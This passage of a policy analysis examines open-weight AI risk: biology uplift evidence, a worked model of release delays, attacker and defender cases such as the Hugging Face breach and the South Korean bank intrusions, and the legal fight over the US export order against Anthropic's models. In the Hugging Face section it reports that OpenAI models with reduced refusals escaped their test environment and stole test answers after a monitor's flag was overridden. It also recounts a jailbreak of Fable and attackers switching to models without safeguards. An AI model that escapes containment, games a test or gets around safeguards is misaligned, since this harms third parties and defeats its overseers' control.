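The hacking results do not carry over to biology. AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other abilities, and the evidence on biological weapons is of a different kind.

The best experiment so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory, chosen to resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

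This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they added no risk, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their central estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. For most purposes, a range that wide would be inconclusive. But the damage term in the formula could be enormous for a pandemic, so even a small rise in the chance of success would matter a great deal.

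The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist might gain either more or less from a model than they did. The most important limitation is that it tested models from mid-2025. Given the lags in the table, open models of roughly that capability have been available since about the end of 2025, and the open models of late 2026 are far stronger. No published trial of the same quality has tested those newer models.

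Most of the evidence on newer open models concerns their willingness to answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of them. Neither result shows that a person with the model would succeed in the lab. The biological risk of current open models is therefore poorly known and could be high or low. The trial doesn't prove that they are safe in late 2026, because it tested older models.

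### What a three-month delay would be worth

A restriction that only delays open models can still be useful, but its value depends heavily on how well defenders use the extra time.

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software. Defenders get it immediately and repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. Criminals can exploit the flaws only once an equally capable open model appears, which takes four months without the rule and seven with it. Each month's harm is then proportional to the number of flaws still unrepaired at the start of that month.

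About 410 flaws remain after four months (1,000 × 0.8⁴) and about 210 after seven (1,000 × 0.8⁷). Without the rule, criminals have 410 flaws to exploit in the first month, 328 in the second and 262 in the third. The rule averts the harm of those three months, about 1,000 "flaw-months" (one flaw open to criminals for one month). From the seventh month on, the rule makes no difference. Without the rule, the total over all future months is about 2,050 flaw-months, so the delay averts 49% of the total.

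The result changes a lot with the speed of repair:

| Flaws repaired each month | Open flaws at month 4 | Open flaws at month 7 | Flaw-months averted | Share of total harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 | 698 | 2,323 | 14% |
| 20% | 410 | 210 | 999 | 49% |
| 50% | 63 | 8 | 109 | 88% |

If repairs are slow, the delay prevents more harm in absolute terms, but most of the harm still occurs after it ends. If repairs are fast, the delay prevents nearly all of the remaining harm, but repairs made during the ordinary four-month lag have already dealt with most of the problem. The share of remaining harm prevented depends only on the repair rate and the length of the delay. At a repair rate of 20% a month, a two-week delay, the length Z.ai chose before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, would prevent about a tenth.

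The example's assumptions favor the rule. It assumes that nobody outside the rule's reach publishes an equally capable model. If a developer in another country does so one month after the original date, the rule averts only the first month's 410 flaw-months, or 20% of the total. The example also assumes that criminals get no help from jailbroken closed models or weaker open ones. And it counts a flaw as repaired when the repair reaches users, which can be some time after the software's makers write it. Until then, a published repair can point attackers to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

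One simplification understates the rule's benefit. Software makers keep adding new flaws, and each generation of models finds old ones that its predecessors missed, so a rule that permanently lengthened the lag from four months to seven would bring a similar saving with every generation.

The difficulty in biology is that vulnerabilities can only be repaired slowly. Human immune systems can't be updated like software, and new vaccines, better air filtration and screening of DNA orders take years. With a repair rate near zero, a three-month delay lowers risk for those three months but barely changes the risk afterward.

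### Small steps that add up

Measuring each release against the open models already out can let small increases in risk add up to a large one that nobody approved. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises expected harm by less than 5%, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 4%. All ten pass, and expected harm ends up 48% higher.

Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench by eight percentage points, which a defender of the release could have called modest. GLM-5.3 then beat Kimi K3 by 22 points, according to Z.ai's own score. Together, the two releases raised the best open-model score from 24% to 54% in less than three months. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with Kimi K3 would have missed more than a quarter of that rise.

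Developers releasing models at the same time create a related problem. If two laboratories are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can correctly argue that stopping its own release would change nothing, even though the combined risk is large.

The objection holds when a government uses marginal risk to write a rule, but not when a developer uses it to decide on a single release. The developer should compare the model with what people can already download, because holding it back won't recall earlier models. The government is choosing among whole series of releases, so it should compare the harm over several years with and without the rule. That comparison uses the same formula, with "the rule" in place of "the release", and must account for which releases the rule would stop. If most of the strong open models come from developers who can ignore the rule, it can't prevent the series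 of releases that accounts for the large total harm.

Measuring from a fixed starting point, such as the open models of July 2024, would capture the accumulated risk, but it can also exaggerate how much of that risk comes from open models. Closed models and defences have both improved since then, and some of today's attacks would have happened without any open model. A fair comparison includes those changes and removes only the open releases.

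Equal increases in a benchmark score also don't necessarily mean equal increases in danger. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without taking full control of any target. A later model might score only a few points higher but complete full attacks for the first time. A regulator who looked only at the size of the increase would allow the release that added the most risk.

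## Whether open models help defenders or attackers more

Defenders can download open models too. On July 24, 2026, a large part of the American technology industry argued in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that this is a reason not to prohibit them. Nvidia and Meta signed it, Google and OpenAI joined within days, and it had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

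Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own technology. Its short safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that openness lets many outsiders find and fix a model's flaws, as they do with open-source software. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories include CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which sell cyber defence. These companies know the subject well, but they would also gain from cheap, capable models.

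The argument that open models help defenders more than attackers holds only if defenders can get and use the models, they can act on what they learn, and their repairs reach vulnerable systems before attackers do.

### Access and the Hugging Face breach

The best evidence that defenders need open models comes from Hugging Face, the company behind the model repository. In July 2026 an intruder planted a malicious dataset there, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, collecting credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2,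 an open model, on the company's own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) described them as American, and a secondary account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identified them as Claude Opus and Fable.

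On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The models got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and stole them.

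A ban on open weights would therefore have taken away the defender's tool without affecting the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but still good enough, because reading a log is easier than breaking into a network. The staff needed a reasonably capable model that would accept the material and run in-house, which is less than the "comparable capabilities" in the letter.

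Vetting defenders in advance might meet part of that need. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security teams. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme beforehand, the filters might not have interfered, although the log would still have gone to an outside service. A small firm may not think to apply until after a break-in.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, used it as one. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports a claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. Such refusals clearly hinder defenders, but a filter that allows attack commands without checking who sent them will also allow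 them for attackers.

Attackers also value models they can run on their own computers. The South Korean security firm Genians found that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models locally, according to NDTV's *North Korean hackers develop AI tools to automate cyberattacks*. Local models would let the group process documents without sending anything sensitive to an outside company.

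### Acting on warnings: the South Korean breaches

South Korea's financial firms had months of warning before break-ins began in late September 2026. They and the authorities had stepped up their vigilance in April, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit flaws by itself (Jun, 2026, *Korean financial firms brace for AI-driven cyber risks from Mythos*). By July, the firms were deploying AI security tools (The Korea Times, 2026, *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats*). By mid-October, the Financial Services Commission, the national regulator, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

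The security company CrowdStrike found infrastructure that the attacker had used and described it in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is a free Chinese program that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. It has no language model of its own, so it has to connect to one. The attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, as Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in further sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The attacker got into one bank through a service that let brokers check the progress of loans, and into another through a system that supported employees' mobile work.

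The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by October 8, nearly a quarter. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, told parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas", according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Rules that keep banks' networks separate from outside ones had also limited the banks' use of external AI services, and officials had been discussing since June whether to relax those rules.

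Those rules count in favour of open models, since a bank can in principle run one entirely inside a closed-off network. The banks could also have used a tool like ARTEX to look for their own weaknesses first. But the models and tools were already available, and they didn't prevent the breaches. Money may have motivated the banks more than warnings did. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reported that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in 11 days, and that banks then increased their security spending.

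The breaches became part of the debate in Washington over Chinese models. In a report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party call South Korea "an early warning" and point to the DeepSeek model behind the attacker's tool. The committees cite public reports for this, so their report does not independently confirm CrowdStrike's findings.

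The link to DeepSeek seems sound, but it doesn't show that open weights made the attacks possible. CrowdStrike believes the attacker probably reached the model through a reseller of hosted access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). If so, someone else was running the model and could have monitored or closed the account. Openness may still have mattered, because anyone can host open weights and some hosts won't vet their customers. ARTEX also works with ChatGPT and Claude, according to Reuters reporting in Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), but it is unknown whether either model would have produced what the attacker needed.

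Another case fits the argument against open models somewhat better. Researchers at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used DeepSeek as the main tool for choosing targets and writing code. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary of what appears to be the same case, adds that Western services had refused offensive tasks. The attacker apparently turned to DeepSeek because of the safeguards on closed models, but had also set up access to closed models.

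None of these cases can settle which side gains more. Nobody can know whether the attacker in South Korea would have switched to a jailbroken closed model, succeeded at fewer banks or given up if open models had not existed. The sample is also skewed, because a breach at a large bank makes the news, while a bank that uses an open model to find and fix a vulnerability has little reason to announce it. Both sides of the debate can cite a case in their favour. At Hugging Face, closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped the defence, while in South Korea the attacker used mostly open models.

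### Repairs, and what inspection can fix

Within days, Hugging Face fixed the flaw the intruder had used. A company with its own engineers and full control of its software can do that, but many organisations have to wait for a supplier to write a fix and then for someone to install it. Open models help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. They do much less to speed up the installation of fixes, so well-run companies may end up safer while those that neglect their software end up more exposed.

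The letter's comparison with open-source software has a different weakness. When an outsider finds a bug in an open-source program, the people running it usually want it fixed, because the bug endangers them. The same is true of an open model that writes insecure code or contains a hidden backdoor. But a model that will help with an attack endangers other people, and an attacker using it has no reason to install a safer version.

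Model weights are also harder to inspect than source code, because nobody can read billions of them and spot the dangerous ones. Outsiders can still run valuable experiments on a model they have downloaded, though finding weaknesses this way doesn't fix them. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed the weights for their tests of safeguard removal.

### Why biology may be different

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim about defence. In Anthropic's reply, published three days later, he judged it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compared the defensive effort to Operation Warp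 Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Biology had already been his greatest worry by far in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei is surely right about speed of repair, but the resources an attack requires currently support the opposite conclusion. A hacking attempt with a cheap model costs very little, and if it fails, the attacker can move on to another bank. A biological attack needs a laboratory, materials and weeks of skilled manual work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear help with such work, though Amodei's argument is about more capable models.

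The number of capable attackers is growing fastest in hacking. After the bank breaches, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people hack "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). A CrowdStrike executive focused on scale, saying AI lets one person go after many targets in a short time. Far fewer people could carry out a biological attack, though each could do far more damage.

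It also matters how many defenders there are. Almost every organisation with a computer has to defend itself against hackers, and no vetting programme will reach them all, so freely available models have an advantage in cybersecurity. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines or screen DNA orders, and they are easier to identify, so a developer of closed models could give most of them access directly. The letter's case for openness is therefore much weaker in biology, even if AI turns out to be very useful for biological defence.

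The Effective Altruism Forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance* sets out the hopeful view that manufacturing a successful pandemic would be much harder if everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments. That is a reason to use AI to work on vaccines, but that work could use closed models, open models or both.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but testing can settle only part of them. A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly banks install patches or how long a country takes to vaccinate its population, which affect the balance between attack and defence just as much. For hacking, measuring that balance would require recording how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after a new model comes out, and how many systems have been patched by then. Equivalent data for biology would have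 to come from real attacks, so judgements there will rest on laboratory trials and estimates.

### Single points of failure

The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous in itself. Such models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. When one fails, everyone who depends on it is affected at once.

Two events that summer support them. The Commerce Department's order in June took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, so any security team that relied on them had to find something else, while a downloaded model would have kept running. The second event was the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach. No outsider was in a position to overrule the staff on call, who, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), decided that the test could continue after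 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the company's agents on June 27.

Having more providers makes it less likely that defenders lose access to every model at once, but more likely that an attacker finds a careless provider.

Open models also have single points of failure. The July breach hit Hugging Face, the repository from which most people download them. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with public models, but an altered copy of a popular model could have spread to many companies. The House committees add that developers can adapt and rename an open model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which would make a flaw in the original hard to trace.

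Hugging Face sensibly recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run on your own machines before anything goes wrong. GLM-5.2 was adequate for that job even though stronger models were available. If a government restricted only future, more powerful releases, defenders could keep such backups, but these would become less useful as attackers' models improved.

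## When sharing a model counts as an export

The United States has no statute for licensing AI models, so in June 2026 officials turned to export law to restrict them. Congress wrote that law for goods, blueprints and software. It covers a file of weights fairly well but a hosted chatbot poorly, and it doesn't restrict most of what a developer publishes.

### Exports, releases and published technology

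The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power over exports, and BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending any of these out of the country is an export. So is a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations treat such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as one until they get a green card.

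Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary commercial software can go to most countries without a BIS licence.

Section 734.7 of the regulations removes published material from their scope. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, according to *Publicly Available*, a guide from the American physics laboratory SLAC. So BIS cannot require a licence for a file that anyone can already download. The next section, reproduced in GovInfo's *Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), also excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

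The exclusion for published material has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make the main parts of a firearm. BIS wrote the firearm exception into the regulations in 2020. It could try to add a similar exception for model weights without a new act of Congress.

### The abandoned rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to put model weights on the export control list. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the rule gave weights their own entry, 4E091, and applied to closed models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations. To perform that many operations in three months, a developer would need roughly 32,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second.

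The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption applies the marginal risk argument. Oddly, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but not to publish them.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before most companies had to start complying. BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* contrasts that statement with what the same administration did 13 months later.

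### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

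Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, it required a licence for any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

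Export lawyers call this kind of letter an "is informed" letter. Under the 2018 act, BIS can tell a single company "individually by specific notice" that it now needs a licence, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute. BIS doesn't have to propose a rule or invite comments first. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security says these letters are familiar but the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

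Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a power in the 2018 act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen. The regulation concerns listed countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere, including Britain and Canada.

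The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the same publicly. In his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order followed as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

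If that was the concern, an export order was a strange remedy, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The department used a power over foreigners to address a problem that had little to do with nationality. If Anthropic had been able to comply exactly, every American could have kept using both Fable and the jailbreak.

Anthropic shut both models down worldwide because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, and it had no reliable way to identify them. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The order extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer.

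### The objection that other models could do the same

By that Sunday, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort, according to SC Media. The signatories sided with Anthropic in a factual dispute about what the jailbreak had exposed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

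Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic names reproduced the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

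Kimi K2.7 matters most here because it is an open-weight model from Moonshot, so the US government could not have shut it off with a letter. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order withheld an ability that anyone could get by downloading Kimi K2.7, and the marginal risk of the reported outputs was close to zero.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and it chose which tests to publish. Its comparison is also narrower than the government's question, because it shows only that the outputs in Amazon's report were nothing special. The same technique might still have drawn something worse from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell without safeguards. Anthropic replies that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities, and that nobody had found one. The government published no evidence of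 its own, so the specific evidence on the public record favours Anthropic.

On June 18, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether any open-weight model had the same ability, and whether the department had tested all models against one standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials name an emerging technology, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

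Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Amodei had argued for such a power a few days earlier, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. There was reason to worry about favouritism, because earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein also notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of similar ability.

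### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he cited "significant progress" in daily talks. The public model, Fable, stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list at any time.

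This partial release makes sense if officials were worried about who had the ability, since the approved organisations ran or defended critical infrastructure. It makes less sense if they were worried about Fable's jailbreak, because the model with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials had evidently begun to sort users by trust, for which nationality had been only a crude proxy.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

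Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up an expressly voluntary government review of advanced models before release. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be when a company that displeases officials might receive an export letter. On June 26 OpenAI, which had received no such letter, released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request.

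The outcome was mixed for safety. The government got a jailbreak fixed in under three weeks and secured better access for its testers. Such a fix could not have reached copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. But Commerce published no threshold for acting, so other developers could not tell what kind of jailbreak would lead to an order against them.

### Whether a hosted model leaves the country

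A customer abroad who uses Fable gets "access to capability rather than possession of technology", as Tech Policy Press puts it. How far the government's existing powers reach depends on whether providing that access counts as an export.

BIS's past practice counts against treating remote access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access isn't enough. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that the bureau doesn't already have that power,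 although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

The government's best reply may be that access gives away some of the technology if a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer converts it into object code, which machines can run but people can hardly read. An expert can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. If that possibility doesn't turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a chatbot's answers. The comparison is legally sound but technically imperfect, because distillation can yield a competing product.

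Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which the export is the model's answer itself. If a model writes instructions that someone needs to build or use a controlled hacking tool, those instructions could be "technology", and sending them abroad would plainly release them. This theory avoids the difficulty about access, but it supports a much narrower order. The department would have to name the controlled items and show that the answers were required for them, and it did neither in the letter. It could also regulate only particular answers, which Fable's filters already did.

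The doubters have the better reading of the regulations as they stood in June. Their argument is strongest when a foreign national in Texas uses a server in Virginia, because nothing crosses a border and the government must rely entirely on the word "release". MOFCOM's draft makes much the same distinction.

### One set of weights, four recipients

In December 2026, the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. An American company with an unpublished model and no special order against it can share the model in four ways.

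| What the company does | What the recipient gets | Is it an export? | Under an order worded like the June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a Canadian engineer in California the weights to work on | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export to Canada | Licence needed |
| Lets a customer in Toronto use the model online | Answers | Disputed; BIS's earlier opinions point to no | Licence needed, if the order is lawful |
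| Copies the weights to its subsidiary in London | The weights | Yes | Licence needed |
| Posts the weights on a public website | The weights, for everyone | Probably not | Unclear |

Without such an order, the company would normally need a licence in these cases only if the recipient was in an embargoed country, on a restricted list or planning a prohibited use.

The engineer's case is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the law classifies weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology, and the 2025 rule also classified them as technology. But weights also resemble object code, since they are numbers that a machine runs and nobody reads. If a court saw them that way, giving them to a foreign colleague inside the country would not be a deemed export, though sending the same file to London would still be an export. If the company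 intended to publish, it might also claim the exclusion for fundamental research.

Model weights are subject to the regulations until they are published, which raises the question of whether publishing them requires a licence. In an older set of official questions and answers, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, the government said that a researcher needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". By that reasoning, a developer needs no licence to publish weights. The case is harder if the developer receives a letter the day before release. It could argue that publication is not an export, but it would risk prosecution if a judge disagreed, and few companies would take that risk.

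The law is thus strictest about the ways of sharing that leave the developer with the most control. The government claimed power over a hosted model, while a public download probably needs no licence. This is backwards for preventing misuse, but it follows from the law's purpose of keeping secrets from foreign states, since a file that everyone has is no longer secret.

### Code as speech

Any attempt to close that gap would raise a free-speech question under the First Amendment. American courts came closest to answering it in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to put it on the internet.

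As a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the export licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts allow prior restraints only with tight procedural limits, and this scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no proper way to challenge decisions in court.

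The full appeals court withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could happen. The withdrawn opinion is not binding, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech.

*Junger v. Daley* is the firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course. The government had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing code, but needed a licence to export the same code electronically. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also performs functions, and the court said the government may regulate those if it has a substantial interest and does not restrict much more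 speech than it needs to. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

Weights fit this reasoning awkwardly because people don't write them line by line or read them as an argument. But researchers do publish them to share results, and others learn from them by experiment. A judge could reasonably treat them as speech that is largely functional and apply the intermediate standard from *Junger*. Under that standard, a rule limited to models that had shown in tests a serious ability to cause harm would have a fair chance of surviving. A ban on all open weights above some size would be much harder to defend, because it would catch many harmless releases. An open-ended letter sent to stop a publication, with no stated criteria, would face the objections that the *Bernstein* panel raised.

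### Informational materials

Congress has also limited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. The Berman Amendment stops the president from using the act to block trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. Federal judges relied on the amendment in 2020 when they halted the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

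Harvard Law Review treats the protection for informational materials as a limit on sanctions that export law lacks. The 2018 export control act appears to contradict that. The text published by GovInfo bars officials from using the act to control any item that the sanctions statute protects. The act makes an exception, but it refers to a different paragraph, about humanitarian donations such as food and medicine. So if weights are informational materials, the Commerce Department may have no more power to stop their publication than the Treasury does.

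That condition is far from certain. The amendment leaves out some materials that the government already controlled for security reasons under older export laws, and Congress has since repealed most of those laws, so the scope of this exclusion is hard to settle. The Treasury has also long read the amendment as protecting only works that already exist. A finished file of weights meets that test but an answer that a model writes on request does not, so the amendment might protect an open release better than it protects a hosted service.

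### Why the courts have settled so little

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued over the June order on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). The company used Fable to build and run its product. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded both the export and the emergency powers statutes. Legion has also raised the informational materials argument. Unlike other challengers of federal agencies, it must contend with the 2018 act, which exempts export decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review.

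The other obstacle is that Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts normally won't rule on a restriction that no longer exists. The government made this argument in a long dispute over 3-D-printed guns, after the State Department gave up control of the design files. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) records the government's claim that the publishers' constitutional case had become moot. Rule changes weakened the encryption cases in a similar way. Anthropic, which had the most at stake in June, negotiated instead of suing.

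As a result, no court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export, whether weights are technology, object code or something else, or whether they are speech or informational materials. Nor has any court decided whether BIS can order a developer not to publish weights, or whether licence conditions, such as Meta's ban on military use, stop weights from counting as published. A developer in the United States can make a good legal case for releasing a powerful open model, but it can't be sure of winning. A developer in China that posts weights from its own servers has little reason to worry about these questions.

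## US controls on advanced chips and the reasons given for them

A developer in China can ignore most American law on publishing weights, but it still needs chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The chip controls of October 2022 and their successors rely on that dependence. They restrict chips based on speed, destination and user, not on what anyone trains with them.

### How the rules measure a chip

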